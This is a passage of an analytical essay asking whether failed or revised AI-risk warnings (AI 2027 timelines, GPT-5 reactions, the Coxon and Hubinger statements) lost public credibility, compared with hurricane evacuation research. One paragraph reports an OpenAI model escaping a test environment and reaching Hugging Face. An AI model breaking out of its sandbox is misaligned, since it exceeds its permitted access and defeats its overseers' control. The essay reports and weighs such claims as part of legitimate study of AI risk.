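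Some reports were less misleading than others. The Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, and The Independent included Kokotajlo's own figure of "around 2030." Lifland, who wrote the project's reply, accepted some of the blame. He said that comparing the mode with the median was wrong but an easy mistake to make, because the project hadn't given its new mode or its old medians much prominence. The project changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. The journalists and the project both seem partly responsible, since the journalists misread the numbers and the project had put one number in the title and left readers to look for the others.

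The error was repeated even after it had been corrected. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on a minor AI-news site, still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034. Both dates are wrong. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 was published and December 2030 after the January revision, while 2034 was the Guardian story's date for superintelligence. The article therefore reported a seven-year delay instead of one of two and a half years. It also missed that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier twice since January.

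### Moving the dates forward again

The first of these moves came on 2 April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median forecasts for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

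The main evidence for the revisions was the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Both forecasters had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing new data, Kokotajlo revised his estimate to 4 months and Lifland revised his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that automated coding would require AI to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He lowered this to one year after a new Anthropic model impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a year at 4 months each.

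The project's median forecasts for AGI, using its strict definition, changed as follows. The April 2026 figures are the January figures moved a year and a half earlier.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

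In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) again reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, along with a new method they trusted more. The method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that coding would be automated at an uplift of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts automated coding in the spring of 2028, close to the other methods' results.

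The agreement made Kokotajlo a little more confident. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs themselves, and they acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views," though they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. They also resolved an ambiguity in their earlier forecasts by deciding that their dates would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This is a sensible thing to forecast, but if governments or companies slow AI down, a missed date will not show whether the forecasters were wrong.

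### The project's grades for its own scenario

The project also compares the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* with what has happened to calculate how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75%, for example, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. In April 2026 the overall pace was about 65%.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, published the objection that this number was an average pulled up by measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which give little direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. By the project's own estimate, the speed-up of AI research from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The project's side pointed out in reply that revenue at the leading AI companies, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

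In August the forecasters raised the project's grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They also admitted some clear misses. The Chinese government had not combined the country's AI companies into a single effort, as it does in the story by mid-2026. The worst quantitative miss was the forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The forecasters suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure this. They may be right, but the explanation also favors them, and they offered it only after the forecast had missed.

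The authors graded their own predictions using measures they chose, and in August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, which gives readers reason to discount the grades. But they published the bad scores with the good ones, and critics used the authors' own 17% figure against them. None of the warnings of 2019 and 2023 contained enough checkable claims to be graded this way.

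### November 2026

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI now accounted for around 80% of the increase. The forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. In the spring, AI's effect on AI research had been among the scenario's weakest predictions.

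*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone between automated coding and AGI. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

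The team acknowledged that its model had failed. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. The team offered several explanations without settling on one, and warned that it had written the post in a hurry and might have made mistakes. If the team is right now, the error that should worry people is the January revision, when it wrongly told the public there was more time.

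The AI 2027 team also dropped its neutral stance of 2025, writing that it was "incredibly urgent to pause or substantially 'pace' frontier AI development." The team's messaging had been escalating since April, and in July it had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

Other specialists moved in the same direction but not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence about how fast AI was automating AI research did not settle whether an AI that excels at such research would soon excel at everything else, where training data may be much harder to collect. Tadepalli also suspected that the speed-up came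 from Anthropic's supply of computing power for experiments as well as from automation. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post but grew less comfortable with them on reflection.

### Coverage of retreats and escalations

At least half a dozen outlets, including three national newspapers, covered the January shift to later dates. The April shift to earlier dates seems to have attracted much less attention. One of the few reports was *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), published by AI Productivity, a small site about AI tools. Someone who relied on newspapers could easily have spent most of 2026 believing the authors had given up on early dates.

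The difference in coverage has possible explanations other than bias against AI warnings. A well-known pessimist saying that catastrophe may be further off is more newsworthy than one saying it is near again. The January news also came with a new model that reporters could write about, while the April post was a short technical update.

The press did notice the November escalation. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan covered it within two days, under a headline about a former OpenAI researcher who had changed his position, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the new forecast left him afraid, sad and angry. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the American site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. So the press will report a move to earlier dates if it is big enough and several experts make it at once.

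These gaps in coverage change how large a reversal looks. Someone who followed Kokotajlo's AGI median saw it go from 2028 to the end of 2030, back to about mid-2029, and then to around 2027 or 2028, which looks like a forecaster responding to evidence. Someone who read only Voss in October and a headline in November saw 2027, then 2034, then 2027 again, which makes him look as if he has no idea.

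### Whether the revisions cost or earned credibility

Nobody seems to have measured trust in the project before and after any of these changes, so the evidence is mostly individual reactions.

The revisions probably increased the project's credibility among specialists overall. People who disagree with the project argue about doubling times and how to interpret METR's data, which they can do because the project publishes its numbers and explains each change. Mowshowitz's main complaint in November was that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier. He also wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important," and that what matters is what happens next. This is a generous standard, and he shares most of the authors' fears. The pseudonymous critic of the model is better evidence, because that critic had no such sympathy and still got errors corrected. The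 revisions still did some damage, because a model that needed correcting in 2025, and whose successor gave less than a 4% chance to something that seems to have happened within three months, doesn't deserve much trust on its own.

Marcus had already dismissed the scenario in April 2025, so the retreat did not lose his trust, though it gave him a new argument. His reaction matters more for shared reputation, because he extended his criticism beyond AI 2027. He moved quickly from one forecaster's revised median to the claim that America had built its "entire national policy" on an unsound idea, and he accused AI companies of profiting from such stories.

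People who took the warning seriously without following the details are the most likely to have felt deceived. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods." The authors had disclosed the later medians on the day they published, but they did so on a blog, and a busy official could reasonably have assumed that a report called *AI 2027* described what its authors expected in 2027.

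The project still had access to journalists after its retreat. In July 2026, six months after the negative coverage in January, Axios published a first look at the group's next major essay and introduced the group as the one whose earlier work Vance had read. This is only one outlet, and journalists can cover a group without believing it, but the January coverage probably did not badly damage the group's reputation.

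AI 2027 has more credibility to lose now than it did in 2025. If 2027 had passed quietly under the original forecasts, that would have refuted only newspapers' misreports of them, because Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 and the others' were mostly later. But in a November 2026 post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All," the project said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If the year ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the project's own prediction will have failed.

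## From dismissal in Washington in 2025 to renewed warnings in 2026

In August 2025 a disappointing product led two White House advisers to declare that the warnings about AI had been wrong. Thirteen months later two AI researchers, one of whom had just resigned from Anthropic, said publicly that the technology might kill everyone, and reached tens of millions of people. If false alarms weaken later warnings about AI as they did in Breznitz's laboratory, the advisers' verdict should have made people less willing to listen to the researchers. This is the closest thing to a real-world test of that effect for AI, but it is a poor test because so much else changed in between.

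### GPT-5 and the verdict from the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 after heavy promotion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that GPT-5 had a string of bugs and that OpenAI cut off access to all its older models, then quickly reversed the decision. Many users felt the new model was a step backward, despite its excellent benchmark scores.

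David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, responded in a 600-word post on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong."

Sacks's post made a narrower claim than its most quoted line suggests. Most of the reasons that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reproduces are about competition. Sacks wrote that five large American companies were building leading models, so no single company or system had taken control. He said openly available models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He also expected many specialised products to share the profits that some had thought would go to one superintelligence. AI models, he noted, were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. He added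 that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change."

None of this shows that a warning had failed. Krishnan called a false alarm years before the predicted dates. The best-known dated warning, *AI 2027*, put its crisis in 2027, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was the end of 2029. A weak model in August 2025 was a fair reason to think early AGI somewhat less likely, but it couldn't prove either forecast wrong.

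The predictions that looked weakest that month came from AI companies. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI." Elon Musk had suggested it would arrive in 2025 or 2026. By the summer, Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had expected AGI within three to five years in April, but was now telling Silicon Valley to stop fixating on it.

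These retreats seem to have done the executives little harm. One market strategist told Goldman that the change was "very healthy," because investors reward execution. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought Altman was playing down AGI to avoid regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. An investor who learns that AGI is further off can still profit from existing products, but a campaigner whose case rests on an early date has much less left to support it. That may be why disappointment over a company's sales pitch did more damage to the people warning about the company than to the company itself.

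Sacks and Krishnan probably never trusted the people who gave the warnings. Lovely places both among the industry figures in Washington who worry that regulation will stifle AI. GPT-5 probably gave them a better argument for something they already believed. That can still affect policy, but it isn't a cry-wolf effect if they had never responded to the warnings.

Not everyone interpreted the August release of GPT-5 the same way. Two weeks later, Wong (2025) reported in The Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that the industry's apocalyptic voices were growing more panicked and "harder to dismiss." Any damage GPT-5 did to the warners' standing in the White House also did not stop California, the country's most important state for AI, from enacting SB 53 in September. Obsolete calls it the first major American AI safety bill.

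### Twenty interviews after the setback

In late 2025 Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for MIT Technology Review, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and asked whether the setbacks had changed their minds. They were still committed to the cause, but most said their timelines had become slightly longer over the past year. Some were glad, including the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who said, "Thank God we have more time."

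Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried that if AGI failed to arrive by the earliest predicted dates, people who had never given short timelines would also lose credibility. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint. Kokotajlo replied that he had expected attacks of this kind. According to Obsolete, he called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest."

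Kokotajlo's reply doesn't really answer Toner. A forecaster who publishes an early date can decide that the attacks are worth enduring, but other people who warn about AI are also harmed by them and don't get to make that choice. The best defence of Kokotajlo is that he was reporting what he believed. If forecasters with short timelines kept quiet to protect their colleagues, the public would hear only from people who expected AGI later and be misled about expert opinion. Keeping quiet might also protect the group's reputation only until the early forecasters turned out to be right.

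Sacks had already done some of what Toner feared. He wrote about "Doomers" as if they had all made one prediction, although their timelines varied a lot. Toner herself told Lovely that most forecasts now ranged from a few years to 20 years, where people had once expected many decades. She thought that even a 30-year wait would make the problem enormously important. (Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, likewise said that the case had never depended on imminence.)

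The interviews also suggest that the harm from the August verdict was political before it was reputational. Kokotajlo said that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. Others worried that an overreaction in Washington could undo the European Union's AI Act, California's new law and the new interest in AGI among some members of Congress. Hinton was more cheerful. He thought the biggest change in recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss," such as Schmidt, were now saying that AI is dangerous.

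### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

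Coxon's complaint was more specific than that line, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

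The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." By 10 September his post had 37 million views.

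These warnings were blunter than those of 2023. The extinction statement had given no date or probability, while Hubinger gave both. He was also describing his own employer's work, which made his admission unusually damaging.

Early news reports handled the figure fairly well. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than" in its headline. The BBC's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), mentioned that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

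The commentary was less precise. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." On CNN he told the presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus replied in a post, assuring Cooper in the headline that AI was "not going to kill all humans by 2030." Coxon spoke only of what might happen, so if people are still alive in 2031, Marcus will have been right without Coxon having been wrong.

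Hubinger's figure is even harder to refute. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, so one uneventful year would be almost no evidence against it. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 60% chance that he is reliable, and that the ten-year risk is 5% if he isn't. After ten uneventful years, Bayes' rule would lower its trust only to 59%. Its trust would fall much further if it misremembered him as nearly certain of extinction.

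### How critics replied

Some replies to Coxon and Hubinger argued that earlier warnings had failed. Others argued that the people giving the warnings, or their employers, profit from alarm, or that the harm AI is already doing matters more. Only the first argument is a cry-wolf reaction, though all three often appear in the same article.

The clearest example is Jones's article for Pull The Plug. Besides the 2023 extinction statement, Jones cites Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Musk's forecast that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. The last three were not warnings, and none came from Coxon or Hubinger. Jones is holding Coxon and Hubinger responsible for the whole technology industry's record, a much wider form of shared reputation than the one Toner had worried about.

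Jones also describes losing trust in the people giving the warnings. When a new "catastrophe" comes along, Jones writes, "I have no idea whether it's actually catastrophic" or whether a company is about to sell shares. Yet Jones still thinks rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and calls those risks serious. So for at least one critic, distrust hasn't removed belief in the danger or reduced the demand for regulation.

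Philip Ball, a science writer, makes nearly the same argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). According to the subheading, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But the article's main example of a bad forecast is a promise by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and that decade isn't over. Ball's stronger objection is that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air."

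Before Coxon resigned, critics were already saying that the people warning about AI had a bad record of prediction. Earlier in 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoted the writer Casey Mock, who had called the doomers' predictions "nearly without exception, wrong." Marcus feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive." He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years isn't a lot of time.

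The charge that people profit from warning about AI was at least as prominent that autumn. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, opens *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) by describing an AI panic, then reveals that it dates from March 2023. This hints that the public has heard such warnings before, but his main argument is about money. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a technology that can end civilisation sounds easily capable of everyday tasks such as handling email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not."

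Marcus made a related argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thought a decade of such talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us. But he defended Coxon against a smear campaign portraying him as a Democratic operative, and considered Coxon and Hubinger good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Ball also thought both men were sincere.

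These critics think the warning enriches AI companies whether it is true or false. They aren't accusing Coxon of lying, so there isn't much he could say to satisfy them. Better forecasts can answer a complaint about past failures, but not this objection. Coxon's resignation answers the cruder suspicion that he was in it for the money, but it doesn't stop his former employer from benefiting from the warning.

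The complaint about present harms has even less to do with credibility. Ball lists fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violation and political deepfakes, and repeats science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's suggestion that talk of extinction creates a smokescreen for them. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still think politicians should deal with fraud first, though that would be an odd position.

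Several critics also objected that Coxon and Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball was unimpressed and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This objection is about the evidence for the new warning, so it would be just as strong if nobody had ever warned about AI before.

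The replies give only modest support to the idea that earlier warnings had used up the public's patience. Jones shows the effect clearly, and Ball and Mock show something like it. But all of these writers had chosen to publish criticism, and Marcus had already dismissed *AI 2027* when it was published. People who quietly stopped paying attention after August 2025 would be much better evidence, but published replies don't include them.

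### Polls, bills and a delayed training run

About two weeks after Hubinger's post, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

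About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). This is the question closest to what Coxon and Hubinger were warning about. It is also easy to say yes to, since hardly anybody wants AI to escape human control, and a person can call keeping control important while thinking that losing it is very unlikely.

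The poll shows that the public was worried, but it can't show that warnings caused the worry. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and only then brought up *The Terminator*. AP-NORC's results also cover only one point in time. Testing whether August 2025 made people less receptive would require answers to the same question from before GPT-5, from the months after it and from September 2026. Without those figures, 64% could be a recovery, a new high or a decline.

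Still, the public hadn't adopted the White House's relaxed view. Two thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Trump was by then resisting calls to slow down because, he said, China would gain an advantage. Unlike the argument Sacks and Krishnan had made, this is one a politician can use without claiming that anybody's warning has failed.

Politicians who did want to act had become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.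 The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three was law, and proposing a bill is much easier than passing one. But they show that some officials were still willing to take political risks on the issue after the White House had called it a distraction. Expert standing seems to have helped. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are saying this, and cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. Ball quotes this with dismay, but it is useful evidence about persuasive power. Sanders was responding to who the warners were, and their supposed failure in 2025 doesn't seem to have bothered him.

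The most expensive response came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a second part, published in November, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no incident prompted the delay.

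In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the danger depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. This conveniently protects his credibility, because a warning that depends on people's choices isn't proven wrong if they choose well and no disaster follows. But it also makes the warning harder to check, because observers can't tell whether a disaster was averted or was never going to happen.

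His second essay also proposed rules for everyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models.

Amodei can hardly be counted among the people the autumn's warnings persuaded, since he had been working on AI risk since 2016. Anthropic's six-week training delay matters more as a reply to the charge of profiting. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice, and a warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when the speaker gives something up. The delay meant less to people who already believed the warnings. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but estimated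 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then attempt an international agreement. Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable."

In another case, officials may have believed the warnings too much. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had resisted letting the US military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without people in the loop, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that Hegseth pushed so hard partly because people who feared AI had spent years telling Washington that it would change the world. If he is right, the warnings were still persuasive but had the opposite of their intended effect. Marcus offers little direct evidence for this, and a defence secretary has other reasons to want better software.

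### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

By late 2026, people could check whether the mood of August 2025 had been justified. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

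Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that allowing six to 18 months for what they predicted within six would have been fairly accurate. Todd had also been too cautious. In March 2025 he published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. His figures implied that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

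This weakens Krishnan's claim that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI. AGI hadn't arrived by October 2026, so the idea hadn't been proved right either, but the evidence for it had become much stronger. The small retreat that Lovely found among the 20 interviewees also looks like a mistake, because they had lengthened their timelines shortly before progress overtook most forecasts.

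Sacks's narrower argument, that no one company was pulling far ahead, has held up better. By Amodei's own account, several American companies were still close together at the end of 2026, and Chinese models were usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind. Sacks deserves some credit for making this argument early.

Todd scored forecasts of what AI could do and how much money it would make. A warning of catastrophe also depends on a claim about harm, which fast progress doesn't establish. Jones could accept every number in Todd's article and still say that none of the promised disasters had happened. But it's difficult to keep calling the warners' *timelines* a false alarm when most forecasters predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

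### Why the rebound spoils the test

The cry-wolf effect depends on people still believing that the earlier alarm was false when the next one comes. Participants in Breznitz's experiments believed this because they knew that the shock had not come. In the AI case, evidence supporting the earlier warning emerged before the next one. AI found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the *AI 2027* team raised its grade for the scenario from about 65% to about 75%, according to an update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Someone who had decided in August 2025 that the warnings were nonsense therefore had good reasons to reconsider before Coxon said anything.

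New evidence can also hide a real loss of credibility. In an example with invented numbers, an audience thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A warning from a source it trusts would multiply those odds by 4, but after a perceived false alarm, a warning multiplies them by only 2. A year of rapid progress multiplies the odds by 3, with or without a warning.

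| Belief in the danger | Before the rebound | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20% | 43% |
| Weakened warning | 33% | 60% |
| Full-strength warning | 50% | 75% |

Suppose the source issues a full-strength warning before its setback and a weakened one after the rebound. The second warning is half as powerful as it would have been without the false alarm, so belief rises from 50% to 60% rather than to 75%. An observer would see only the rise and conclude that the false alarm did no harm. To detect the damage, the observer would need the bottom right-hand figure, which describes a world where AI progress recovered but nobody had ever declared the warnings wrong.

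The error could also be in the opposite direction. If the rebound made people think the warners had been right all along, it may have raised trust above its level before GPT-5. Coxon and Hubinger would then have benefited from the events of August 2025, because people can trust a source more after critics have wrongly mocked it than if nobody had tested it.

The people giving the warnings also changed. In 2025 Sacks was attacking a loose group of forecasters and campaigners, whereas in September 2026 the message came from a researcher giving up his career and a senior scientist at the company he had left. The audience was different too, since Krishnan's job was AI policy and many of the people who saw Hubinger's post may never have heard of the GPT-5 disappointment. The 37 million views are ambiguous because they include people who were frightened or amused and people who scrolled past.

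The two years do count against the most pessimistic version of Toner's fear, that one embarrassing episode would make people stop listening for a long time. A year after the White House called the warnings wrong, the press, the public and part of Congress were paying attention to new ones. But AI progress had given them a reason to. If progress had stayed slow through 2026, Coxon would have been asking people to believe a warning that didn't seem to be coming true, and they might have responded very differently.

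In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could show one random group a reminder of GPT-5 and the statements by Sacks and Krishnan, show another a neutral article about AI, and then give both groups Hubinger's warning. Both groups would have experienced the same AI progress, so any difference in how seriously they took him would come from the reminder.

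## Tornado and hurricane warnings that did not come true

Weather forecasters issue thousands of warnings that are not followed by a disaster, and researchers can interview the people who received them. AI has no comparable record, because few warnings have included dates and the predicted disaster has not yet happened. Storm warnings are therefore the best evidence outside the laboratory on whether false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. Hurricane researchers have found little sign that they do. Tornado researchers are divided, and two of them think false alarms lead to deaths.

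### Bertha and Fran

In July 1996, with Hurricane Bertha approaching, the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the beachfront, barrier islands and other low-lying parts of the coast. Bertha came ashore in North Carolina instead. Later that summer the governor gave an almost identical order for Hurricane Fran, which also hit North Carolina.

The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter used the two orders to test the cry-wolf effect. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach, both coastal towns, at the entrances of large stores. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% of them had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times.

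Those percentages imply that very few people gave up on the warnings. If 24% changed their behaviour and the share leaving rose by 18 points, about 21% must have stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3% did the opposite. That 3% is where a cry-wolf effect should appear, because these people obeyed the first order and ignored the second. (The calculation assumes that everyone answered about both storms, though some may have been away for one of them.)

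But Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase in evacuation doesn't prove the false alarm did no harm. Without Bertha, perhaps 70% would have evacuated before Fran.

When the interviewers asked people whether they would leave for another hurricane, 48% said it would depend, about a third said yes and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned the storms that had missed, although one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often." The largest group thought their homes were safe. And 81% of those who said no had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran, so most of them were not people who used to evacuate and stopped because of false alarms.

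When people in the survey named their most reliable source of information, 15% to 18% chose the Weather Channel, a cable television station, and only 6% to 8% chose the governor's office. Among those who said that evacuating again would depend on something, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow describes this as a significant loss of credibility for officials, but the team had no measurement from before Bertha, so the governor's credibility may already have been low.

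If Dow is right about the officials, people can stop trusting the person who gives a warning and still take the danger seriously, as Jones did with AI.

### Repeated evacuation orders

Two storms are too few to show whether people tire of warnings. Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, traced the decisions of 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, through six storms that threatened the coast in a little over three years:

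| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

The last column roughly follows the wind speed. It does not fall steadily, as it should if false alarms had worn people out. Floyd drew the biggest response, even though several storms had just missed the county and 63% of these residents had been advised to evacuate at least five times in their lives.

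The 123 respondents were unusually committed, since they had volunteered for a follow-up survey and returned it by post. In a separate telephone survey of 536 people along the coast, 62% of those in Horry County had evacuated for Floyd. That is still well above the figures for Bertha and Fran, although the samples aren't strictly comparable.

South Carolina had another run of evacuation orders from 2016 onward. According to an early estimate in an article in The Conversation, 70% to 75% of the state's coastal residents left for Hurricane Florence in 2018, up from 64% for Hurricane Matthew in 2016. The article attributes the high figure partly to experience, which had made residents "hurricane-savvy."

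When Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019, many people in the Southeast faced their fourth evacuation in four years, according to Insurance Journal's *Hurricane Dorian Means 4th Evacuation in 4 Years for Many Southeast Residents* (2019). The mayor of Hilton Head heard residents say they were tired of leaving and wanted to ride this one out. Morgan's *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes* reports that most people in some evacuation zones did stay.

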